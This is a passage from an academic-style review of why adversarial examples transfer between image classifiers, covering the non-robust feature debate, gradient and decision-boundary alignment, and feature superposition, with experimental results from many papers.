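Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), replying for the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses*, gave an example. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by only 0.1. The feature is robust because no attack can change its sign. With random targets, it starts out unrelated to the new labels, but the attack always pushes it 0.1 towards the target. A network can learn that slight correlation and then apply it to clean images, where the feature is much stronger. With fixed targets, the feature starts out strongly indicating the wrong label,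 and a shift of 0.1 cannot reverse that.

Goh measured the leak by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. On the random-target images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, well above chance. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but that matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet; the corresponding total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. The leak could therefore explain a substantial part of the random-target result. It could explain more than 23.5 points if deeper networks can exploit robust features that a linear classifier misses. On the fixed-target images, the same classifier reached only 6.81%, below chance, so the fixed-target result of 43.7% is safer to rely on.

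Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network was simply copying the old one through its labels, a process called distillation. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, kept the 18,768 training images that it mislabelled, and trained a new network on those images with the wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set, although the training images were unperturbed. Wallace also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing. A new network trained only on the clothing correctly classified 91.04% of handwritten digits.

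A network can evidently learn a lot from another network's mistakes. But Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had this kind of copying in mind. The perturbations reproduce the patterns that the first network responds to. A second network that learns these patterns will do well on clean images only if the patterns occur there and predict the right labels. If the first network had responded to meaningless quirks, the second would have learned those quirks and done poorly on clean images.

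### Perturbations that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that such quirks also exist. The method needs the network under attack, f, and ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, of the same design but with different random starting weights. The attacker looks for the image x′ within the budget that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y) over the ten other networks

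where t is the target label and y the correct one. The first term pushes f towards the target. The second penalises any change that moves the other networks away from the correct label, which leaves the attacker with changes that affect f alone.

Nakkiran tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used to make them, and counted a transfer only if this network predicted the target label. Nakkiran also used the images to repeat the fixed-target relabelling experiment. All figures in the table are percentages.

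| Attack and budget | Success on f | Transfer to a new network | Correct labels after relabelled training | Shifted labels after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per colour value | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, overall length 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

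The new attack fooled f about as often as PGD did, but almost never fooled the fresh network. A network trained on the resulting images learned nothing useful from the perturbations and relied on the visible shapes, so it gave most clean images the shifted label. Every network therefore seems to have both shared weaknesses and its own. According to Nakkiran, the gradient that PGD follows has one part that reflects the data and one that does not. That could be one reason extra attack steps can improve success on the surrogate without improving transfer.

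Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw it as support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer also did not help a new network learn to classify clean images. When they added Nakkiran's images to their comparison of learning and transfer, the new point fell on the existing trend line. The images also count against the idea that training on any labels that match a network's predictions is enough to copy it. Their labels match f's predictions almost perfectly, but a network trained on them does not come to resemble f on clean images.

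The team's reply stressed that networks trained on fixed-target images prefer the non-robust features to the visible ones. That was true in their own experiment, but when Nakkiran used ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255, the networks favored the visible features by 40.4% to 23.7%. The preference evidently depends on the details of the attack and the training.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns, in which a classifier must tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Overfitting can therefore make a network fragile even when the data contain no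 fragile patterns. Nakkiran did not test whether the resulting attacks transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks like these, which do not directly use features of the data, "adversarial bugs" and notes that the 2019 theory does not cover them.

The relabelling experiment shows that at least some of what PGD adds to an image also occurs in clean images, where it helps predict the label, and that a separately trained network can learn to use it. The formal definition of a non-robust feature doesn't guarantee this. As Nakkiran objected, any robust feature becomes "non-robust" if it is made sensitive to some faint pattern that never occurs in real images. But an attack on such a feature would change only the meaningless pattern, and a network trained on the resulting images would fail on clean ones.

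The experiment does not establish how much of transfer is due to these useful patterns. A perturbation might contain a useful pattern and still fool a second network for some other reason, such as a quirk that the two networks share because of their design. A perturbation that transferred widely, but from which a new network learned nothing, would be evidence that transfer can have other causes. Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer, and a new network learns nothing from them, so they cannot rule out such causes.

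### Learners that do not use labels

If the features belong to the data, one might expect other kinds of learner to find them too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. After training each network, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to its outputs and measured the classifier's accuracy.

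They used a different kind of training set from the 2019 paper instead of the relabelled images. Each example is made by altering a randomly chosen image until a network's last internal layer gives similar outputs for it and a second image, then giving it the second image's label. Using a standard network produces images with mostly non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues reached 87.68% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on them. A robust network produces images with mostly robust features. Ordinary training on those gave 85.40% accuracy on clean images and 48.20% under attack with a budget of 0.25 in overall length, compared with 4.49% under the same attack after ordinary training on the original images.

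Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with natural images. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.79 with robust features and 0.43 with non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories, the diffusion model scored 0.86 and 0.14, while ordinary training with labels scored 0.88 and 0.65. Conversely, non-robust features taken from a contrastive network and built from random noise gave 60.02% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 18.71% with ordinary training.

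Attacks transferred well between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 when all three had trained on labels. They transferred poorly between a ResNet-50 trained on labels and one trained by contrastive learning, even though the two had the same architecture. However, part of the difference between training methods comes from the attack's objective. Attacks that maximised the full contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a simpler attack that pushed the network's output away from its original value reduced it to 33.20%.

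Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than "real" features. But the original definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label, and a network that never sees labels has little reason to keep a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them. For transfer, this dispute matters less than the results, which rule out a simple version of the view in which the data alone determine which weaknesses networks share. The training objective also matters, and in these experiments it mattered more than the architecture. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for something like this when they said that some useful features might be learnable only by certain architectures.

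A feature is useful if it helps on average, so it can still mislead a classifier on a particular image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports a set of unaltered test images that robust networks classify more accurately than standard networks do, and links the standard networks' errors to non-robust features.

### Fragile parts of visible features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small parts of features people can see, such as the texture of a dog's nose, even though perturbations look like noise. Such a texture is easy to alter on its own, but it normally appears with the rest of the dog.

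To test this, they trained networks on images relabelled so that the networks would learn non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images in which only the features of a robust network could reveal the category. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random targets scored 21.4% to 23.4%, but the leak that Goh identified could account for some of that. With fixed targets, which control for the leak, they scored only 11.1% to 14.3%. On a nine-category version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, the fixed-target networks scored 21.8% to 24.4%. The visible features should push fixed-target scores below chance, so even a modest excess is evidence that the two kinds of feature are connected. It does not show that most non-robust features are connected to robust ones.

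The same study offers a rough measure of how much two standard networks have in common. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 94.1% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy was only 58.3% on images built to contain the features of another standard ResNet-50, but 79.9% when the features came from a slightly robust one. Springer and colleagues concluded that robust features are more widely shared. They suggested that a visible object has many small parts that predict its category equally well, and that each standard network may use a different subset of them.

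The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A small change to an image is enough to make a standard network respond as it would to a different image, so the images built from its features remain closer to the random pictures they started from, and those pictures may mislead the second network. Still, partial overlap between the features two networks use would fit the finding that transfer is often stronger in one direction than in the other. If one network relies on a few common patterns and another relies on those and many more, attacks on the first should fool the second more often than attacks on the second fool the first. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

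### Whether both networks make the same mistake

If a perturbation works by adding the features of a particular category, a victim that uses the same features should make the same mistake as the surrogate. An untargeted success rate doesn't measure whether this happens, so Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, separately counted cases where the victim gave the surrogate's wrong label and cases where it gave a different wrong label. They used CIFAR-10 and two other ten-category datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and STL-10 (photographs).

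Waseda and colleagues found that most of the victims' mistakes were the same as the surrogate's. In one test, they ran a ten-step targeted attack on ResNet-18 with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested the altered images on VGG-16. Among the images that fooled ResNet-18, VGG-16 made the same mistake on 426 and a different one on 250. So 63% of these mistakes matched, compared with about 11% if VGG-16's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. Some categories are easier to confuse than others, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Waseda and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.99 between the rate of matching mistakes and the overall rate at which victims were fooled, but this is less impressive than it looks because matching mistakes make up most of the overall rate.

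The 250 different mistakes are harder to explain with the simplest form of the view. On STL-10, about 20% of the images in a one-step targeted attack caused two networks to make different mistakes, even when the networks had the same architecture and starting weights. As the perturbation budget grew, the rate of different mistakes stayed about the same or rose.

Waseda and colleagues suggested that one perturbation can contain features of two categories, and that two networks can weight those features differently. They tested this by computing perturbations meant to make ResNet-18 give one randomly chosen label and VGG-16 another. On CIFAR-10, this worked for more than 90% of the images. They then ran the relabelling experiment twice on the same perturbed images, once with each network's wrong label. Training on ResNet-18's labels produced new networks with 51.3% and 53.9% accuracy on clean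 images. Training on VGG-16's labels gave 71.0% for a new VGG-16 but 10.2% for a new ResNet-18, which is no better than chance.

A single perturbation can carry useful patterns for two categories at once. The paper describes all of its results as better than chance, but the 10.2% result is an exception. The features that misled VGG-16 may be ones that a ResNet-18 does not readily learn when other patterns are present, or training may have failed in that case. When the researchers used two copies of ResNet-18 instead of the mixed pair, all four accuracies were between 50.1% and 59.2%.

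If shared features cause matching mistakes, an attack restricted to features that several networks use should produce more such mistakes. Waseda and colleagues computed the perturbations on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together and again tested them on VGG-16. Matching mistakes rose from 426 to 842, while different ones fell from 250 to 216. The attack also failed to fool ResNet-18 itself on 1,988 of the 5,000 images, up from 414. One would expect this if the joint attack replaced patterns that only ResNet-18 used with patterns that other networks used too.

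The researchers' plots of the networks' decision boundaries also suggest a geometric description of the same results. Two networks may place the boundaries between wrong categories in similar positions, so that a step in one direction moves an image into the same wrong region of both. The researchers did not conclude that non-robust features cause every matching mistake.

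## The view that gradients and decision boundaries line up

The geometric account explains transfer by directions and distances in the space of images rather than by what a perturbation contains. If two networks' gradients point partly the same way, a change that raises one network's loss also raises the other's. If their decision boundaries lie at similar distances from the image, a change that crosses one boundary will probably cross the other. The gradients may align because of shared patterns in the data, but researchers can measure the alignment without knowing its cause.

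### Broad regions of error

Early explanations attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this made transfer harder to understand, because there is no reason for highly irregular networks to make errors at the same points. If networks are nearly linear, a perturbation only has to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss to cause an error. Many perturbations satisfy both conditions. When the researchers moved a handwritten 4 along the fast gradient direction, the network's wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. Two networks are much more likely to share an error that fills a broad region than one at an isolated point.

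They also wanted to explain why networks often agree on the wrong label. They hypothesized that trained networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, whose weights change little from one training sample to another. To test this, they made adversarial images to fool a deep network and showed them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to certain stored points. When the deep network and the linear classifier both got an image wrong, they gave it the same label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

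The gap between the two fits the hypothesis. But 54.3% is far above the chance level of about 11%, even though an RBF network is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the network behaves partly like a linear model. The agreement may also arise because some digits are easy to confuse. Agreement is lower on ImageNet, which has 999 wrong labels for each image. When Liu and colleagues took a single step along VGG-16's gradient, two networks gave the same wrong label to 13% to 35% of the images that fooled both.

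### Why weak agreement can be enough

Suppose two linear classifiers each take 10,000 input values and give every value a weight of +1 or −1. The weights have the same sign for 5,500 values and opposite signs for 4,500. The dot product of the two weight vectors is 5,500 − 4,500 = 1,000, and each vector has a length of √10,000 = 100. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 1,000 / (100 × 100) = 0.1, so the angle is about 84 degrees, which would look almost perpendicular in a drawing.

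The attacker moves each of the 10,000 values by ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score for the correct label. For the victim, 5,500 of these changes lower the score and 4,500 raise it, so the net effect is that of only 1,000 changes. Both classifiers have a margin of 5, so the label switches once the score has fallen by 5.

| ε | Fall in the surrogate's score | Fall in the victim's score |
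|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 5 (label switches) | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 5 (label switches) |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.063 (16/255) | 627 | 63 |

The victim withstands ten times as large a change as the surrogate, but that change is still only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255. The common budget of 16/255 is more than twelve times that, so weak alignment is enough when the budget is this large. Random changes of 0.01 would typically move either score by about 1, compared with 10 for the transferred attack.

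A minimum-distortion attack would stop at 0.0005, where the surrogate's label switches. By then, the victim would have lost a tenth of its margin. The attack would transfer only if the victim's margin on that input were 0.5 or less.

### The alignment formula

The general rule comes from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018). Here g_S and g_V are the gradients of the surrogate's and the victim's loss at the clean image, |g| is the length of a gradient g, and θ is the angle between g_S and g_V. The attacker may add any perturbation δ whose overall length is at most ε.

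1. If the perturbation is small, the victim's loss rises by about δ · g_V.
2. The attacker knows only g_S and does the most damage to the surrogate by spending the whole budget in that direction, so δ = ε g_S / |g_S|.
3. Substituting this δ into step 1 gives a rise of ε (g_S · g_V) / |g_S|, which equals ε |g_V| cos θ.
4. A white-box attacker would move along g_V instead and raise the victim's loss by ε |g_V|.

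Dividing the third result by the fourth leaves only the cosine:

transfer damage = white-box damage × cos θ

Damage here means the rise in the victim's loss, not the success rate. In the example, the transferred attack does a tenth of the white-box damage but still succeeds at any budget above 0.005. For attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, a similar ratio replaces the cosine. Its numerator is the total size of the victim's gradient entries where the two gradients' signs agree, minus the total size of those where they disagree. Its denominator is the total size of all the victim's gradient entries. When all entries have the same size, as in the example, the ratio equals the cosine.

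The cosine predicts the outcome from the gradients at the clean image. Gu and colleagues describe a metric that measures the outcome directly by dividing the change in the victim's output under the surrogate's perturbation by the change under a white-box perturbation. The two measures agree only to the extent that the linear approximation holds.

The formula also gives the budget that an attack needs. Let d_S and d_V be the lengths of the shortest perturbations that take the image across the surrogate's and the victim's boundary. Under the same approximation, the transferred attack needs a budget of

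ε = d_V / cos θ

For two linear classifiers, a minimum-distortion attack moves the image a distance d_S, just far enough to cross the surrogate's boundary. If the victim's boundary is a distance d_V from the image, the attack crosses it only if cos θ is at least d_V / d_S, where θ is the angle between the two classifiers' gradients. With a cosine of 0.1, the victim's boundary would have to be at least ten times closer to the image than the surrogate's. If the two boundaries are equally close, the attack transfers only if the gradients point in exactly the same direction.

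Because d_V depends on the victim, transferring an attack from a robust network to a fragile one requires a smaller perturbation budget than the reverse. This may be one reason transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other.

### Testing the formula on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tracked the cosine between the surrogate's and victim's gradients, the size of the victim's gradient, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. They defined variability as the variance of the loss at a given input across surrogates retrained on fresh samples of data. If variability is high, the weak spot that an attack finds may exist in only one trained copy of the surrogate.

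They trained six kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 images for surrogates and victims. Each kind had a more complex version and a simpler one, usually made by penalising large weights more heavily. For every kind they could attack by gradient, the simpler version had smaller gradients and better resisted white-box attacks. Attacks made on simpler surrogates also tended to transfer better, even when the surrogates were trained on a fifth as much data. Attacks lost less of their white-box effect in transfer when the surrogate's and victim's gradients had a higher cosine similarity. The main results also held in a second test, on software that detects malicious Android apps.

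Part of this agreement was almost guaranteed, because six of the ten models attacked using gradients were linear, and for a linear model the formula is exact apart from limits on the input values. The size of the gradient also predicts vulnerability poorly across different kinds of model. The complex version of logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable classifier.

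The digit experiment also included random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no usable gradient. Their gradients therefore can't be compared with those of other models by cosine similarity, but attacks made on most of the other models fooled them with small perturbations. One tree, for example, tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attacks' success depended on the position of the forest's decision boundary, which a gradient can only approximate.

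### Perturbations that barely work

Experiments support the prediction about minimum-distortion attacks. Liu and colleagues used very small perturbations that always fooled the surrogate, but the other ImageNet networks remained 84% to 100% accurate on the perturbed images. Large perturbations transferred far more often. Size alone does not explain this, because random noise of about the same strength still left the networks 67% to 86% accurate.

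*FlyHack* (2026), which compared 50 models of the fly's visual system with six small convolutional networks, is a closer test because it scaled each perturbation to the smallest size that fooled its source model. Transfer between the fly models was 15% at this minimal size and 61% at a fixed budget. Between convolutional networks of the same size, it was 29% at the minimal size and 50% at the fixed budget, but with only 24 outcomes per budget.

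Demontis and colleagues therefore recommend attacks that make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong label within the perturbation budget, instead of stopping at its decision boundary. The formula also implies that a minimum-distortion attack should transfer better from a surrogate that is harder to fool, because d_S is larger. In their digit experiments, the simpler surrogates did need larger perturbations.

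### Directions that two networks share

Two networks can be vulnerable in many of the same directions without having the same gradient. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proves how many mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with a given gradient. The maximum is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of input values if that is smaller. The limit exists because the squared cosines between one direction and a set of perpendicular ones cannot add up to more than 1. With a cosine of 0.1, there can be 100 such directions, so attacks from 100 surrogates could in principle all work on one victim even if the surrogates' gradients were all perpendicular to each other.

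The researchers used this result to estimate the size of the adversarial subspace, their term for the set of directions in which a perturbation fools a network. For each MNIST digit, they built perpendicular perturbations of length at most 5, all tilted towards the surrogate's gradient, and counted how many worked.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Directions that also fooled the victim | Random mixtures that fooled the victim |
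|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 63% |

The last column gives the success rate of perturbations drawn at random from the space the directions span. A large share of these perturbations succeeded, so the shared errors fill a region rather than a few separate lines. Tramèr and colleagues argued that two such regions are more likely to overlap when they have more dimensions. But for the convolutional pair, only about one direction in seven transferred.

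These counts depend on the budget. Under the linear approximation, doubling it halves the cosine an attack needs and so quadruples the number of possible directions. A length of 5 is also a large budget, since spreading it evenly over 784 pixels changes each by 18% of the brightness range. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) likewise found no sharp cutoff. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as the subspaces gained dimensions, and grew fastest over the first few.

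Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different models lie. They moved in a straight line from a test digit until each of two models' predicted labels changed, then compared the two distances. They used three kinds of direction: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest digit with a different label, and towards a random input that the model classified differently. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either boundary in all three kinds of direction.

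For two ordinary neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, and the gap to the victim's boundary was 0.32. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum would cross a typical victim's boundary, whereas the worked example needed ten times the minimum, so digits are evidently a favourable case. Even on digits, the gaps were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to its method of handling ten categories.

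Liu and colleagues drew a similar map for one ImageNet photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient and the other a random perpendicular direction. The regions in which the five networks gave the correct label had closely matching outlines, and all were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. VGG-16's region had a small hole in which it was wrong and the other networks were right. A minimum-distortion attack could end up in such a hole and fail to fool the other networks.

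The map may also explain why targeted attacks rarely transfer. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the plane, so following the surrogate's gradient may not lead to the chosen label in either the surrogate or the target. Far from the photograph, the networks also gave different wrong labels from one another.

### Cases where transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues built a counter-example to the idea that attacks will transfer between two accurate classifiers if both are easy to attack. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them.

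They then altered two pixels in the centre of each image. In every 3, one pixel was positive and the other negative; in every 7, the two had the same sign. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly. The quadratic model relied on this product, but the linear model could not compute it. An ordinary gradient attack still easily fooled the linear model, and flipping the signs of the two pixels easily fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. To fool both, the attacker had to combine the two perturbations.

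Vulnerability alone is therefore not enough for transfer. The result is equally consistent with the geometric account, because the two models are sensitive in different directions, and with the view based on shared features, because the models use different features.

An attacker can also avoid transfer on purpose. In the worked example, if the attacker changes only the 4,500 values on which the weights disagree, with ε = 0.01, the surrogate's score falls by 45 and its label switches, while the victim's score for the correct label rises by 45. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, did the equivalent with deep networks by raising one network's loss while lowering another's, which required both networks' gradients. On ImageNet, their attack fooled ResNet-50 99.63% of the time and VGG-16 0.58% of the time, compared with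 99.87% and 50.28% for an ordinary attack. Like Nakkiran's perturbations, these show that many directions harm only one network. An ordinary attack transfers because it does not avoid the directions that harm both.

### The limits of one-step reasoning

The formula treats the loss as linear, but real networks quickly depart from linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that in piecewise-linear networks, an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces, and that the network changes pieces more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The finding rules out exact linearity, but the argument about transfer only requires the loss to keep rising along the path, which it can do while crossing many pieces.

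Tramèr and colleagues tried an attack that stays within the region around the image where the network is exactly linear. On a shallow network, it found adversarial examples for 93% of inputs, but only 17% of these transferred, compared with 95% for a single gradient step. If exact linearity caused transfer, this attack's examples should have transferred well. The low rate is easier to explain as another case of perturbations that barely fool the surrogate, because the attack accepts any point where the predicted label changes. On a deeper network, it found no adversarial examples within the same limit on perturbation length, whereas FGSM always found one.

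A network's gradient can also change direction after a very small change to the image. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) added random noise of at most 1/255 to each value of ImageNet photographs. The average cosine similarity between the gradients before and after was 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.36 for the transformer Swin-B. If invisible noise changes a network's gradient this much, the gradient's similarity to another network's at the clean image is a weak predictor of whether a ten-step attack with a budget of 16/255 will transfer.

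Jiang and Chen tested this for a common addition to attacks, randomly resizing and padding the image at every step. They checked whether alignment could identify the images on which the addition changed the outcome. The addition's effect on alignment at the clean image did not identify them for any of the eight pairs of networks. Alignment averaged over the ten steps was informative for all eight pairs, but the typical correlation was only 0.22.

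*Teach Me to Trick* (2025) reached a compatible result using a surrogate trained to imitate several other networks. One-step attacks on this surrogate transferred well, but its advantage faded when attacks took many steps. The paper suggests that the surrogate had learned the other networks' decision boundaries near the data but not farther away.

Applying the formula again at every step would fix it. For very small steps, multiplying the victim's gradient by each move and adding up the results gives the exact rise in the victim's loss. This requires the victim's gradient at every point on the path, so it measures the result of the attack instead of predicting it.

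### Whether alignment explains transfer

Some geometric findings nearly restate transfer. If two networks' decision boundaries lie close together along the direction of an attack, then almost by definition the attack works on both. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries are also close in random directions, which is more informative because nothing about the attack guarantees it. Researchers can also measure the cosine between the two networks' gradients at the clean image before running any attack, so predictions based on it can turn out to be wrong.

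Liu and colleagues found that the average cosine between the gradients of two ImageNet networks was only 0.01 to 0.04, and they described the gradients as almost orthogonal. But two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, and it is as often negative as positive. All ten pairs of networks had positive averages, so their gradients agreed slightly but consistently. As the worked example shows, slight agreement over many pixels can be enough for adversarial examples to transfer.

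The same figures give less support for using the cosine to rank pairs. The next table groups the pairs by cosine and gives the average success rate of single-step attacks along the gradient, where the formula applies most directly.

| Pairs of networks | Cosine between gradients | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two ResNets | 0.03–0.04 | 83% |
| VGG-16 and any other network | 0.02 | 82% |
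| GoogLeNet and a ResNet | 0.01 | 82% |

The most aligned pairs had three to four times the cosine of the least aligned ones, but almost the same transfer rate. The perturbations were large, which may have hidden differences in transfer. The victim's sensitivity also matters. GoogLeNet had the lowest cosines with the ResNets but was the easiest network to fool. It was also the least accurate of the five on images with strong random noise, which is independent evidence that its boundaries lie unusually close to the images.

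Results outside ordinary image classification are also mixed. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no significant correlation between cosine and transfer damage (0.20, p = 0.70). Those figures imply only about six pairs of models, and the paper attributes the null result partly to a faulty surrogate. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), which attacked classifiers of radar signals, the attack whose gradients best matched those of the victims transferred less often than a rival attack. In *FlyHack*, the convolutional networks of the same size had an average cosine of −0.08, yet half of the fixed-budget attacks between them succeeded.

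The measure may be part of the problem. Cosine similarity over the whole gradient counts every pixel, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out that robust models largely ignore many of them. The original evidence is also narrow, since researchers established the theories of gradient similarity and adversarial subspaces on MNIST, mostly with undefended networks, as Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack*.

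The best evidence that alignment is a cause of transfer comes from deliberately changing the alignment. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet so that their gradients were perpendicular to those of a reference network. Transfer fell as alignment fell. The training must have changed how the networks respond to the perturbations, because a transfer attack never uses the victim's gradient and so would not be weakened by merely distorting it. The training could also have made the networks less sensitive in general. Separating that effect from the effect of alignment would require comparing victims that are equally hard to fool in a white-box attack but differ in their alignment with the surrogate.

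## The view that networks store features in similar ways

One proposal explains partial agreement between two networks' gradients by how networks store the features they detect. Each layer of a network describes an image with a list of numbers called activations. Many researchers who study how networks work internally assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that a stronger feature moves the activations further in that direction. ResNet-18 has to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but it has only 512 activations just before its final scores. At most 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the categories' directions must overlap.

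A layer can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in small artificial networks. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images, because most images lack most of the features. But an attacker can combine features in ways that ordinary images never do. If two networks overlap their features in the same way, the same combination should disturb both.

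### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two activations and stores three features: cat, dog and grass. It multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds the results. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction. It then labels the image "cat" or "dog", depending on which feature has the larger readout.

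In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) compare two such arrangements. The feature names and the image here are invented. Both networks store cat along (1, 0) and dog along (0, 1). Network A stores grass along (0.71, 0.71), equally close to cat and dog. Network B stores it along (0.71, −0.71), close to cat and partly opposed to dog. The image has cat at a strength of 0.5, dog at 0.6 and no grass. The attacker adds grass at a strength of 0.1.

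| | Cat readout | Dog readout | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either network, before | 0.50 | 0.60 | Dog |
| Network A, after | 0.57 | 0.67 | Dog |
| Network B, after | 0.57 | 0.53 | Cat |

Grass is not evidence for either animal, but adding a little of it changes network B's label. In network A, grass raises the readouts for both animals equally, so the label stays the same.

A white-box attacker would also change the cat and dog features. The most efficient attack on B raises cat by 1, lowers dog by 1 and raises grass by 1.41, all scaled to the budget. The most efficient attack on A does not change grass. The cosine between these two directions is 0.71, so under the alignment formula an attack made on either network does 71% as much damage to the other as a white-box attack would. Different storage reduces transfer here but does not eliminate it, because both networks still use the cat and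 dog features in the same way.

For an attack to transfer, two networks must share the pattern of overlaps between their feature directions, but not the exact coordinates. Stevinson and colleagues prove that if one network's directions are a rotated copy of the other's, the best attack on both is the same.

### Attacks in a controlled setting

In a study first released in October 2025, Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, mostly zeros, divided into one block per class. The correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the list into fewer activations than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. Both steps are linear. Because the labelling rule is exact, the researchers could check that a perturbation had fooled the network without changing the correct answer.

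They derived the best perturbation for raising the score of class k relative to class j:

δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (w_k − w_j)

Here δᵢ is the change to input number i, vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that number, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which it reads the two classes. The average cosine between this prediction and the perturbations that PGD found was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions, the cosine was about 0.

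The match is less striking than it looks because, in a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows the closely related gradient of the loss. Changing the amount of crowding gave a stronger result. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 75.8% for four classes and 11.1% for eight.

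To study transfer, the researchers trained networks from different random starting weights and varied which classes tended to be active together in the inputs. The table gives results for pairs of networks, with six classes in two dimensions. Similarity is the correlation between the two networks' sets of overlaps.

| Classes active together | Similarity of arrangements | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
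| None in particular | 0.18 | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours in a cycle of all the classes | 0.92 | 98% |

When the data had no correlations, each network arranged its features differently. When correlations were strong, nearly all the networks arranged them the same way, and attacks transferred almost every time. Superposition alone was not enough for transfer, since the networks trained on uncorrelated data had just as much of it as the others. The researchers call superposition "sufficient (though not necessary)" for adversarial vulnerability, but that claim is about whether attacks exist, not whether they transfer.

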